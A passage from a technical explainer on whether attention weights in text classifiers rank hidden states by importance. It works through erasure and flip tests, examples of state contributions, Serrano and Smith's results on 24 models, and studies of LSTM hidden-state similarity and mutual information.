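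| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.450 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.120 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −1.0 | −0.080 | 0.53 |

The contributions sum to a lead of 0.405, which gives the predicted class a probability of 0.60. State 3 contributes more than the whole lead, so erasing it alone flips the decision, and the smallest flipping set has one member.

When states are erased in order of attention, state 1 goes first and the lead rises to 0.61. Erasing state 2, which favors the rival, raises the lead again to 1.40. These two erasures remove 65% of the attention and make the model more confident. Erasing state 3 lowers the lead to 0.20, but the prediction doesn't flip because state 4 remains and outweighs state 5. Erasing state 4 makes the lead negative and flips the prediction. This order therefore requires erasing 4/5 of the states, compared with 1/5 for the contribution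 order.

A random ranking does better on average than the attention ranking. Of the 120 possible orders, 24 begin with state 3 and flip the decision at once, 12 need two erasures, 22 need three and 15 need four. The other 47 don't flip it until no states are left. Counting those as five erasures gives an average of 3.4. Nearly half of the orders (58) flip the decision in fewer erasures than the attention ranking.

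Attention misranks the states in this example even if importance includes influence toward any class. Under that definition, state 2 could deserve its high rank, because it influences the output even though it pulls toward the other class. But if we sort the contributions by size, ignoring their signs, state 3 still comes first and state 1, with 40% of the attention, comes last. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could be defined this broadly and that their flip test uses the stricter definition.

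### When the product ranking is optimal

The product ranking multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's probability. With two classes and no constants, the gradient from the previous section reduces to

$$g_i = p_{\hat y}\,p_r\,s_i$$

The two probabilities are the same for every state in the text. Multiplying by $\alpha_i$ therefore gives the contribution times a positive constant, so the product ranking matches the contribution order. In example A, this ranking puts state 3 first, and erasing that state alone flips the prediction. The gradient ranking also puts state 3 first, because that state has the highest margin.

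Constants in the output layer break this equality because they don't depend on the weights, so the gradient leaves them out. With $b = b_{\hat y} - b_r$, the product ranking orders the states by $\alpha_i(s_i - b)$ instead of $\alpha_i s_i$. It places heavily weighted states too low if the constants favor the predicted class and too high if they favor the rival. A small $b$ rarely matters, and computing the contributions directly avoids the error.

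A larger problem arises with more than two classes, because the gradient then averages over all the rival classes, weighting each by its probability. The prediction flips if just one rival overtakes the predicted class, and the average can obscure the importance of the state that keeps that rival behind. Suppose a model without constants has three classes, "sports", "politics" and "business", and predicts "sports" for a text with four equally weighted hidden states.

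| State | Margin over "politics" | Margin over "business" | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.10 |

"Sports" leads each rival by 0.5, so both rivals have the same probability and the gradient follows the plain average. Erasing states in the order of the product ranking removes state 2 first. That leaves "sports" ahead of "politics" by 0.5 and ahead of "business" by 0.07, so state 1 must be erased too. Erasing state 1 alone would have been enough to flip the prediction, because the other three states together favor "politics".

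The approximation is good when one rival class has nearly all of the probability not assigned to the predicted class and is also the rival that can overtake it with the fewest erasures. Neither condition is guaranteed with the five or ten classes in Serrano and Smith's datasets, so even the product ranking may need more erasures than the minimum required to flip the prediction.

### Example B: states that agree

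If we keep the attention weights from example A and change the state margins to 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.05, the contributions are 0.400, 0.275, 0.135, 0.120 and 0.084, and the lead is 1.014.

The attention ranking matches the contribution order, but erasing states in that order doesn't flip the prediction. The lead is 1.02, 0.97, 1.02 and 1.05 after one, two, three and four erasures. No other ranking can flip the prediction without erasing all five states, because the lead is always an average of the remaining margins and must lie between the smallest and largest of them. This keeps the lead between 0.9 and 1.1 and the predicted class's probability between 0.71 and 0.75.

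State 1 holds 40% of the attention, but erasing it moves the lead by less than 0.01 because the remaining states provide the same support for the predicted class. Erasing any other single state has an equally negligible effect on the decision, so the result doesn't mean the model should have attended to a different state instead.

If at least one state has a negative margin against some rival, erasing all the other states flips the decision. Otherwise, the decision cannot flip before the last erasure, whichever ranking sets the order.

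When a few states disagree with the rest, a flip is possible but may come very late. If a text has 100 equally weighted hidden states, 95 with a margin of 1 and five with a margin of −1, the rival overtakes only when fewer than five supporting states remain. Even with the best ranking, the flip requires erasing 91 states. Agreement among states delays the flip under every ranking, so the fraction removed can be 0.91 even when the ranking has no mistakes.

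The attention ranking does poorly in example A because it took four erasures to flip the prediction when one would have been enough. With a linear output layer, an experimenter can measure this gap for every text whose prediction can flip before all its states are erased, by comparing the number of erasures needed in attention order with the size of the smallest set of states whose erasure flips the prediction. Texts like example B belong in a separate count, because their decisions don't show which order is better.

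### Where the shortcut stops working

The derivation requires one attention layer followed directly by a linear classifier. A softmax or sigmoid can follow the classifier, because it doesn't change which class ranks first. But if there is a nonlinear hidden layer between the context vector and the output, the lead is no longer a sum of separate contributions, and how much one state supports the predicted class depends on which other states are still present.

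There is probably no equally fast method that works for all such networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies the related problem of finding the fewest yes-or-no inputs to switch so that a classifier changes its decision. For a linear classifier with a threshold, this can be solved in polynomial time. For networks with hidden layers, the paper proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Unlike erasure, this problem allows inputs to be switched on as well as off. The proof also concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out quick answers for many individual texts.

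In networks that apply attention to words and then to sentences, the result covers only the final attention layer, where it gives the smallest set of sentence states whose removal flips the prediction. A change in a word's weight passes through the recurrent sentence encoder before it reaches the classifier, so the word states have no fixed contributions of this kind.

Transformers are even further away, with many attention layers and nonlinear functions between them, but researchers can still measure how much each token adds to a single attention layer's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) does this in a Llama language model by multiplying the attention weight by the relative length of the token's value vector and by how closely that vector aligns with the output. Across all tokens, the attention weight alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. Leaving out the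 first token of each text raised the figure to 45%. These contributions can't show which tokens would flip a decision, because they describe a layer's output vector and don't compare the predicted class with a rival.

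## What the first erasure experiments found

In 2019, Serrano and Smith ran the erasure tests on 24 trained classifiers. Erasing states in order of attention often changed a decision after fewer erasures than erasing them at random. But in 16 of the models, the states could carry information from neighboring words or sentences. In 10 of those 16, erasing states by the gradient ranking, which ignores the size of the attention weights, took fewer erasures than erasing them by attention for more than half of the texts.

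### The texts and the models

The classifiers predict either the topic of a question or the rating that goes with a review.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Topic | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 |
| IMDB | Film rating | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 |
| Amazon | Product rating | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 |
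| Yelp | Business rating | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 |

For each dataset, Serrano and Smith trained six models, combining two kinds of attention with three kinds of encoder. The encoder turns word vectors into the states to which attention assigns weights. The word-level models have a single attention layer over all the words. The sentence-level models follow Yang and colleagues' two-layer design, so their final attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences. All 24 models use additive attention and end in a linear layer, so the arithmetic of contributions applies to each model's final attention layer.

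The recurrent encoder is a bidirectional gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU is similar to an LSTM, but it has two gates instead of three and keeps no memory apart from its hidden state. It can carry information from one end of a text to the other, as an LSTM can. Still, none of the 24 models contains an LSTM, and applying these results to LSTMs is an extrapolation. (Ordinary LSTMs do flip late too, as Mohankumar and colleagues found a year later.)

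The convolutional encoder computes the state for each word from only that word and at most two neighbors on either side. In the sentence-level models, it treats neighboring sentences the same way. The models with no encoder pass the word vectors straight to the attention layer, so the vector for "dull" contains no information about "not". These vectors are not strictly hidden states, but erasure works on them in the same way, so "state" includes them from here on.

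The word-level GRU models reached accuracies of 75.5% on Yahoo Answers, 49.1% on IMDB, 56.6% on Amazon and 62.3% on Yelp. Leaving out the encoder lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of attention. On Amazon, Serrano and Smith could not match the accuracy that Yang and colleagues had published, and they suspected undertrained word vectors and small training batches. This gap matters less for the erasure test, which examines what drove the model's decision, whether right or wrong. Serrano and Smith also report the same patterns on the datasets where their accuracy came close to the published figures.

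### Erasing one state

The first experiment compared the effect of erasing the hidden state with the most attention to that of erasing another state chosen at random from the same text. Erasing the top state changed the output probabilities more in the vast majority of texts. When the random state had the larger effect, the difference was nearly always close to zero, and the two attention weights tended to be close too. Such near-ties are only weak evidence against the claim that attention ranks states correctly. The sentence-level models for Yahoo Answers were an exception, because the random state more often had the larger effect despite a clearly lower weight.

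The effect sizes were less reassuring. Even when the top state had 0.4 more attention than the random one, erasing either state often changed the output by nearly the same amount. The top state's effect was clearly larger only when the gap in attention was wider still. The formula for a single erasure allows for this, because erasing a heavily weighted state does not change the lead if that state's margin equals the current lead.

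The decision flips tell a similar story. This table gives the percentage of test texts with each outcome in the eight recurrent models.

| Recurrent model | Only the top state flips it | Only the random state flips it | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers, sentences | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB, sentences | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon, sentences | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
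| Yelp, sentences | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |
| Yahoo Answers, words | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 90.3 |
| IMDB, words | 14.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.3 |
| Amazon, words | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 91.6 |
| Yelp, words | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 91.4 |

In the sentence-level models, when erasing either the top-weighted state or a randomly chosen one flipped the decision, but not both, the top-weighted state was responsible in 74% of texts on Amazon, 82% on Yelp, 87% on Yahoo Answers and 90% on IMDB. Amazon reviews average just over four sentences, so the randomly chosen state there was often the one ranked second, which makes 74% a respectable result.

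In the word-level models, erasing the state with the highest attention weight almost always had a larger effect than erasing a random one. Serrano and Smith call the stronger pattern in these models unsurprising, because a random word in a long review usually has a tiny attention weight, and erasing it barely changes the context vector whatever its state contains.

In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither erasure changed the sentence-level models' decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically choose among ten or fewer sentences, though they thought it was probably explained in part by evidence being spread over several sentences. For most texts, the experiment therefore doesn't show whether the state with the highest attention weight was the most important.

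### Erasing down the ranking

The main experiment erased states until the decision flipped. Attention often beat the random ranking, so the weights carry information about which states matter. In many of the models, however, attention did far worse than the gradient and product rankings.

In 10 of Serrano and Smith's 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, following the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer erasures than following the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts, often far more. In all 16, the gradient ranking did better than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it did worse on.

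The second count limits how often attention can win. If the gradient ranking wins at least 1.6 times as often as it loses, attention can win on at most 1/2.6 of the texts, or about 38%, and it can reach that limit only if the two never tie. In the six models where the gradient ranking won on at most half of the texts, attention won on at most 31%, and at least 19% were ties. Ties should be common in the sentence-level models, since a review with four sentences allows only four possible counts.

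Whenever erasing hidden states in gradient order flipped the model's decision with fewer erasures than attention order, a smaller set than the one chosen by attention was enough to flip it. Smaller sets may also exist for some of the texts where attention order tied or won, since gradient order is not always the best either.

*Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024), a doctoral thesis that returns to the 2019 experiments, raises the objection that this comparison exaggerates small differences. The two rankings may start with the same heavily weighted states and differ only among hundreds of words with weights near zero. The attention ranking could then need 60 more erasures than the other, though no reader of a heatmap would distinguish a weight of 0.0004 from one of 0.0003. The thesis answers this objection with the share of the original attention that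 each ranking had erased by the time the decision flipped.

If the rankings differed only among tiny weights, those shares would be nearly equal. In most of the models, the shares for the gradient and product rankings were lower than the attention ranking's by around 0.25 or more. Some reduction is expected, because the attention ranking removes the most attention possible in any given number of erasures, but differences among tiny weights can't explain a gap that large. Serrano concludes that in a substantial number of texts, a gradient-based ranking must have skipped states with a considerable share of the attention, erased a state with much less, and still flipped the decision sooner.

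### Why multiplying by the gradient helps

The product ranking usually needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient ranking, as the contribution formula, attention weight times state margin, predicts. The product ranking uses both factors, while the attention ranking omits the margin and the gradient ranking omits the weight. But the product ranking averages the margin over the rival classes, which is one reason it can still do worse with five or ten classes.

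The best numerical evidence comes from an experiment in the appendix, where Serrano and Smith erased only the first state in each ranking. If that flips the decision, the first state is by itself a smallest flipping set. The table shows the percentage of texts where this happened, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, sentences | 11 | 14 | 15 |
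| Recurrent, words | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Convolutional, sentences | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| Convolutional, words | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| No encoder, sentences | 32 | 37 | 43 |
| No encoder, words | 19 | 11 | 32 |

In all 24 models, erasing the state ranked first by the product ranking flipped more decisions than erasing the state with the highest attention weight. The gap was widest in the word-level convolutional model for Amazon, at 35.4% against 8.1%. So for at least 27% of those reviews, erasing one state was enough to flip the decision, but a different state had the highest attention weight. In the recurrent models the gap was only 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Ranking the state with the highest attention weight first was seldom provably wrong there, mainly because few of those models' decisions depended on any single state.

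The gradient ranking's record is mixed, and the published account of it contains a slip. In their appendix, Serrano and Smith write that the gradient's first state flipped the decision less often than attention's in 14 of the 24 models. Adding up the percentages in their own tables gives the opposite split: less often in 10 models and more often in 14. (One of the 14 differences is just 0.1 points, which rounding could reverse.)

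Nine of those 10 models are word-level, and the formula suggests why. Among a hundred or more words, the state with the highest gradient may have almost no attention, so erasing it would have almost no effect. The weights are rarely that small among five sentences, so ignoring them does less harm to the ranking.

The slip affects one of the paper's inferences. Because the gradient ranking seemed worse at finding single decisive states, Serrano and Smith concluded that it must usually gain its advantage on texts where both rankings need several erasures. This no longer follows for the sentence-level models, since the gradient's first choice was better than attention's in 11 of the 12. The inference does hold for the word-level recurrent models, where the gradient's first choice was worse on three datasets and about equal on Amazon, yet the gradient ranking still did better on more texts overall.

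The gradient ranking can start badly and still finish ahead of the attention ranking because of the order in which it erases states. With two classes and no constants in the output layer, it erases every state that supports the predicted class before any state that opposes that class. It can waste erasures on supporting states with hardly any weight, but once the supporting states are gone, any remaining opposing state flips the decision. The attention ranking erases heavily weighted opposing states before the flip, and each of those erasures delays it. When a flip takes dozens of erasures, these delays can outweigh the gradient ranking's few wasted erasures at the start. The real models have more classes and the rule holds only approximately for them, but the results fit it.

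### Late flips and the reach of the encoder

Serrano and Smith were struck by how many states they had to erase under every ranking, especially in the word-level recurrent models. For several of the distributions they plot, the median fraction removed, or even the lower quartile, was 1 or very close to it. In those cases, at least half of the texts kept their label until all or nearly all of the states were erased. When the fraction was exactly 1, the label changed only after the vector of zeros replaced the last state, and the order of erasure played no part in the change.

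In many texts, removing the heavily weighted states did not change the label. This is odd for tasks with five or ten classes, where changing a film's rating from 8 to 9 counts as a flip. It is also odd because a softmax tends to produce a few large weights and many tiny ones, so a heatmap suggests that a handful of words determined the label. Serrano and Smith argue from this result that the heavily weighted states in those texts were not actually "the reason for the decision".

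That conclusion is a little too strong. A label can also survive because the remaining states support it just as well, in which case the heavily weighted states were one reason among many. The late flips under the product ranking suggest such redundancy, because that ranking would have put a small decisive set near the top in most texts that had one. Only differences between rankings can show that the attention weights order the states wrongly.

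Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the redundancy. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles had reported in 2017 that recurrent encoders in translation models can shift a word's information to a neighboring position, so that attention appears to be off by one word. In a classifier, the encoder might spread the evidence from a few informative words over many states. Erasing the state at "dull" would then have little effect, because dozens of other states would also contain information from that word.

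The comparison between encoders supports this. Decisions flipped much earlier in the word-level convolutional models, whose states can draw on at most five words, than in the recurrent ones. Models with no encoder needed a much smaller fraction of their states erased still. In the word-level Amazon model with no encoder, between 0.5% and 12.4% of reviews needed more than half of their states erased, depending on the ranking.

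In the sentence-level models, switching from a recurrent to a convolutional encoder made less difference. The documents contain few sentences, so a convolutional window of two sentences on either side often covers most of the text. In an average Amazon review, which has four sentences, it covers almost as much as a recurrent encoder does.

The encoder had the same effect here. Erasing the state that the product ranking placed first flipped 11% to 19% of decisions in the word-level recurrent models, 20% to 35% in the convolutional ones and 21% to 40% in those with no encoder. At least these shares of texts therefore had a single state whose erasure flipped the decision.

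Within each dataset and kind of attention, the models shared the same learning rate and dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training), which makes the comparison fairly well controlled. There was only one model per combination, so some of the variation between models may be chance, although a pattern that recurs on four datasets is less likely to be due to chance.

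Less context also changed how the rankings compared. With no encoder, attention generally did as well as the gradient ranking or better, although the product ranking often still needed fewer erasures. This may be partly because decisions flipped so early. When two or three erasures are enough to flip a decision, a ranking does badly if its first few states have no weight, as the gradient ranking's often do. In the word-level models with no encoder, erasing the gradient ranking's top state flipped 11% of decisions on average, while erasing attention's top state flipped 19%.

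But earlier flips don't show that attention had become a better guide by the same amount. The random ranking mostly flipped decisions sooner too, especially on Amazon. Serrano and Smith take this as a sign that the models with no encoder make more brittle decisions. A word such as "love" is little help in deciding whether a rating should be 8 or 9, and without context the model may choose a class by such a thin margin that almost any erasure can change the decision. The Yahoo Answers results fit this account. Words such as "basketball" identify a topic clearly, and in the word-level model without an encoder, erasing one state, either the one with the highest attention weight or a random one, left 92.4% of the decisions unchanged.

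*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* later found the same order of encoders with a different test, which deleted words from the input in attention order on five other datasets. On average, flipping the decision required deleting 57% of the words for a GRU, 56% for an LSTM, 45% for a convolutional network and 41% for a simple network that processes each word separately. The GRU and LSTM figures are nearly identical, which makes it more plausible that Serrano and Smith's results carry over to LSTMs, although deleting words also changes the remaining hidden states.

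The encoder's role also matters for the stronger claim that attention ranks the words themselves. It took much more erasure to change the decisions of the recurrent models than those of the convolutional models or the models with no encoder. Much of the evidence in the recurrent models must therefore have been in states other than those of the words that first supplied it, so a weight on one state can't be read as a weight on the matching word.

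### The authors' conclusion and its limits

Serrano and Smith write in their abstract that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They make a stronger claim in the paper's last sentence, that "as an importance ranking, it fails to explain model decisions". The milder claim fits the evidence better. Attention beat random order in many of the models, the top-ranked state usually mattered more than the state it was compared with, and attention was competitive with gradients when there was no encoder. But the experiments do show that, for these models, the ranking can't be trusted to have found the decisive states in any particular text.

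They found that even in the texts where erasing states in order of attention flipped the decision first, the number of erased states was often still too large to serve as an explanation. They also left open the possibility that attention "may yet be interpretable in other ways".

Some of the limits the researchers acknowledge concern the models. They tested only additive attention with one set of weights per text. Other forms, such as the multi-head attention and self-attention in transformers, might behave differently. The researchers also erased states only at the last attention layer, and earlier layers might work differently.

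Their other main reservation is that the flip test ignores a state's influence toward classes the model did not choose. A test that included this influence would need a way to compare one state's influence on several classes with another's, and a criterion other than a flip for deciding which state is most influential.

Serrano also points out that, whichever measure is used, the correct ranking of hidden states is unknown. Researchers often check an explanation method on texts built so that they know which words the right answer depends on. This doesn't work for hidden states, because the encoder may have moved the information from a word such as "dull" to any other state. The 2019 experiments also did not compute the smallest sets of states whose removal flips the model's decision, so it is unknown how far attention fell short of the best possible order in the 24 models.

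## Why LSTM hidden states weaken the ranking

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread evidence over many states, but they did not test LSTMs or measure how similar the states were. Mohankumar and colleagues did both in 2020. They found that an LSTM's hidden states tend to point in similar directions, and they argued that this makes the attention weights much less meaningful. If the states are nearly the same, it hardly matters which of them get the weight.

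### The erasure test on ordinary LSTMs

Mohankumar and colleagues trained models for 14 tasks. Eight are binary text classification tasks. Four of these classify the sentiment of film-review sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, SST) and of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. The other four are classifying whether a tweet reports a bad reaction to a drug, whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey, and two diagnoses from hospital records. The remaining six tasks are inference between two sentences (SNLI), paraphrase detection on pairs of Quora questions, and four question-answering tasks. Three of the question-answering tasks come from bAbI, a set of artificial stories whose questions require one, two or three supporting sentences, and the fourth uses CNN news articles.

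The ordinary model has a single LSTM layer that reads from left to right, followed by additive attention and a linear output layer. Each hidden state is a list of 256 numbers (128 for bAbI).

On several datasets, Mohankumar and colleagues had to erase a large fraction of the hidden states in attention order before the decision flipped, and they called the ranking's usefulness there "questionable". The tasks probably explain some of the delay, though. On IMDB, the decision had to change from positive to negative, which should usually take more erasures than a move between neighboring ratings in Serrano and Smith's ten-class version.

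Question answering was the exception. Decisions flipped after few erasures because attention tended to fall on the answer words. In one bAbI story, Sandra and Daniel both go to the garden, and the question asks where Sandra is. Erasing the states at the answer words leaves the model unable to produce "garden". This is good evidence for the ranking on the simplest bAbI task, where the model was right 99.1% of the time. The evidence is weaker on the tasks with two and three supporting sentences, where accuracy was 40.1% and 47.7%. A model that often picks the wrong answer may be choosing by a small margin, so almost any erasure could change its choice.

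In paraphrase detection, the flips came late. Mohankumar and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a model has to read the whole sentence to decide whether "How can I improve my English speaking ability?" repeats an earlier question. That is plausible, but the erasure test can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that many states contain the same evidence. Punctuation made up 11.6% of the tokens in the Quora questions but received 23.0% of the attention, which would be unexpected if the weights simply followed the words that need comparing.

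### Measuring how similar the states are

Mohankumar and colleagues measure similarity with conicity. To calculate it, take the mean $\bar h$ of a text's hidden states, find the cosine of the angle between each state and that mean, and average the cosines:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i \cdot \bar h}{\lVert h_i \rVert\,\lVert \bar h \rVert}$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point the same way. For comparison, the researchers calculated the conicity of vectors with random directions in the same space.

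| Task | LSTM states | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Anemia records | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes records | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Quora questions | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 0.48 | 0.12 |
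| bAbI, three sentences | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The random figures vary mostly because the texts differ in length. Each vector is part of the mean it is compared with, so even unrelated vectors have some similarity to it. In a space with many dimensions, this similarity is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ vectors. SST sentences average 17 words, which gives 0.24, close to the measured 0.25. The diabetes records average 1,700 words, which gives 0.02.

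The LSTM figures are far above this baseline on every task, but Mohankumar and colleagues' description of the states as lying in a "narrow cone" somewhat overstates how similar the states are. A cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, and 0.43 to about 65 degrees. At 45 degrees, where the cosine is 0.71, a state's component perpendicular to the mean direction is already as large as its component along it.

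### From similar states to a stable context vector

Moderate similarity can matter more than those angles suggest, because attention takes an average. Split each hidden state into a part along the mean direction $u$ and a remainder $r_i$ at right angles to it, so that $h_i = a_i u + r_i$. The context vector is then

$$c = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i a_i\Big)u + \sum_i \alpha_i r_i$$

The remainders of all the states add up to zero because the states' sum points along $u$, so the second term disappears when the attention weights are equal. Unequal weights leave some of it, but the remainders still partly cancel if the attention covers many states. The context vector then lies mostly along $u$, and changing the weights affects that part only to the extent that the states extend different distances along $u$. Two quite different sets of weights can then give nearly the same context vector and the same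 prediction.

The cancellation fails when one state has nearly all the attention. The context vector is then almost equal to that state, so moving the weight to another state replaces the vector completely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How does Attention Affect the Model?*, describe the same limit geometrically. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the context vector always lies in the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If the hull is small, attention has little room to change the result. In their framework, a smaller hull for a text of the same length means that the network expresses the text's meaning more precisely, so they do not regard it as a defect. Both views could be right, since tightly clustered states may help the classifier while leaving little to learn from the weights.

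They also point out that adding an attention layer changes the gradients during training, which changes the word vectors and hidden states. The similarity therefore depends on the whole trained model, not just the LSTM equations.

Mohankumar and colleagues checked the argument by randomly shuffling the attention weights among fixed hidden states, a test that Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had introduced in 2019. Mohankumar's team measured the resulting change in class probabilities by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. With two classes, this is the size of the change in either probability, so a move from 0.82 to 0.75 gives 0.07.

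For a two-class model with a linear output layer, the expected effect can be worked out exactly. Random shuffling makes the lead vary around the plain average of the state margins, $\bar s$, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \alpha_i^2 - \frac{1}{n}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}{n-1}}$$

The first factor is zero when the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single state in a long text has all the attention. The second factor is the spread of the state margins. In example A, the margins have an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.40. In example B, where the states agree, the standard deviation is only 0.02, so shuffling has almost no effect.

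Mohankumar and colleagues reported the median change in output separately for texts with different maximum weights, because the concentration of attention matters. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's output barely changed. A heatmap displays which weight belongs to which state, and for those models this pairing had little influence on the prediction.

### What each state predicts alone

Conicity compares the states with each other. Tutek and Šnajder instead assessed each state by its state margin, the lead it would produce in the classifier's output if it received all the attention. They converted each margin into a probability, where 0.5 is neutral, and averaged these probabilities over the states of correctly classified texts.

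Their models were single-layer BiLSTMs for two-class tasks. The table gives the results with additive attention, along with what happened to the F1 score when they replaced the trained weights. (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are averages of five runs.)

| Dataset | Average words | Average per-state probability | F1, trained weights | Points lost, equal weights | Points lost, shuffled weights |
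|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 31 | 0.887 | 95.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 0.811 | 90.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| SST | 17 | 0.712 | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| IMDB | 234 | 0.625 | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Anemia records | 1,927 | 0.568 | 92.4 | 21.6 | 22.4 |

On AG News, where the task is to tell world news from business news, a hidden state taken alone gives the right answer an average probability of 0.887. Since no probability can exceed 1, at most 23% of the states can favor the other class. On 20 Newsgroups, the limit is 38%. In these two models, most positions in a correctly classified text therefore support the model's answer, including positions whose words have nothing to do with business or hockey.

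The evidence is weaker further down the table. Tutek and Šnajder show an SST sentence in which most states have nearly the same probability as the final prediction, but an average of 0.712 could also come from a mixture of strongly positive and neutral states. On the anemia records, the average state is close to neutral. Attention matters more there, and replacing the weights lowers performance by more than 20 points.

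The kind of attention also matters. With dot-product attention, shuffling the weights on 20 Newsgroups reduced accuracy by 36.8 points instead of 14.1, although the two models were almost equally accurate with their trained weights. The average per-state probability was also lower, at 0.687.

Training gives the network a reason to put the answer in so many states. The error signal reaches each hidden state partly through the context vector, and that part equals $\alpha_i$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to $c$. The gradient is the same vector for every state in the text. Training therefore pushes all the states in the same direction, toward the correct class, and differs only in how hard it pushes each one. (Another part of the signal passes through the attention scores.)

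A model without context gives "the" the same vector in every text. Moving that vector toward "positive" for one review would worsen the prediction for the next negative one, so training can't fully fit it to each review's label. An LSTM can make the state at "the" positive in one review and negative in another. The loss doesn't discourage this, even on tasks that hardly need context. On IMDB, Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTM was 89.5% accurate, while a network with attention that processed each word separately reached 88.3%.

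If recurrence spreads the answer across hidden states, adding recurrent layers should make the attention weights matter less. In a small appendix experiment, Tutek and Šnajder found results consistent with this. With one LSTM layer, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 5.0 points on SST, 3.9 on AG News, 14.1 on 20 Newsgroups and 13.4 on IMDB. With two layers the losses were 1.2, 0.3, 5.6 and 3.8, and with three they were 0.7, 0.1, 0.0 and 1.4. F1 with the trained weights stayed about the same or rose slightly. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive because they did not tune the deeper models carefully, but the losses shrink with each added layer on all four datasets. Shuffling did not lower the three-layer model's score on 20 Newsgroups, so a heatmap of its weights has no bearing on that score.

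### States that no longer stand for their words

A hidden state that mostly encodes the answer may retain little information about its own word. Tutek and Šnajder tested this by estimating the mutual information between word vectors and hidden states. Mutual information measures how much knowing one narrows down the other, and it is zero if the two are unrelated.

Mutual information is impractical to compute for lists of continuous numbers, so they first turned the vectors into labels. They chose 1,000 words, collected up to a million occurrences of them, and sorted the word vectors into 1,000 clusters and the hidden states into another 1,000. Each occurrence then had a word label $a$ and a state label $b$, and the estimate is

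$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of occurrences with both labels. If each word's states fell into a cluster of their own, the estimate would be high. If the states clustered by topic or sentiment regardless of the word, it would be low.

For the 1,000 most frequent words, the ordinary BiLSTMs scored 1.57 on 20 Newsgroups, 1.94 on AG News, 2.32 on SST, 2.46 on IMDB and 3.71 on the anemia records. For comparison, Tutek and Šnajder used a variant that adds the word vector directly to the hidden state. It scored between 4.35 and 5.47, which they consider close to the best realistic score. On AG News and 20 Newsgroups, the ordinary BiLSTMs scored little more than a third as high as the variant.

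Mutual information is lowest in the two datasets where single hidden states came closest to giving the answer alone, and highest in the anemia records, where single states contained the least information about it. This pattern would be expected if information about the answer displaces information about the word in the hidden states, although there are only five datasets.

The estimate can miss information about a word, because clustering groups vectors by their largest differences and the word's identity could be encoded in smaller ones. A low score shows that the word no longer determines the state's broad position, but it doesn't prove that the state has lost the information.

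Hidden states can lose the identity of their words without becoming similar to each other, and the reverse is also possible. If each state in "not a dull moment" stored the previous word, the state at "moment" would hold "dull". The states would differ as much as the words do, and attention could rank them perfectly, but a heatmap would shade the wrong word every time. If instead the states shared a large component meaning "favorable review" and each had a small component identifying its own word, every state would still represent its word. But if the classifier used only the large component, its prediction would be the same whichever state got the most attention.

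Similarity between hidden states can therefore make attention's ranking of those states unreliable. Even a correct ranking of states may not show which words matter, because a state may no longer mainly represent the word at its position. In Amazon reviews, punctuation made up 10.5% of the tokens but received 34.0% of the attention. If the states at punctuation marks summarize the context, as Mohankumar and colleagues suggest, this is mainly an example of the second problem.

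### How much conicity explains

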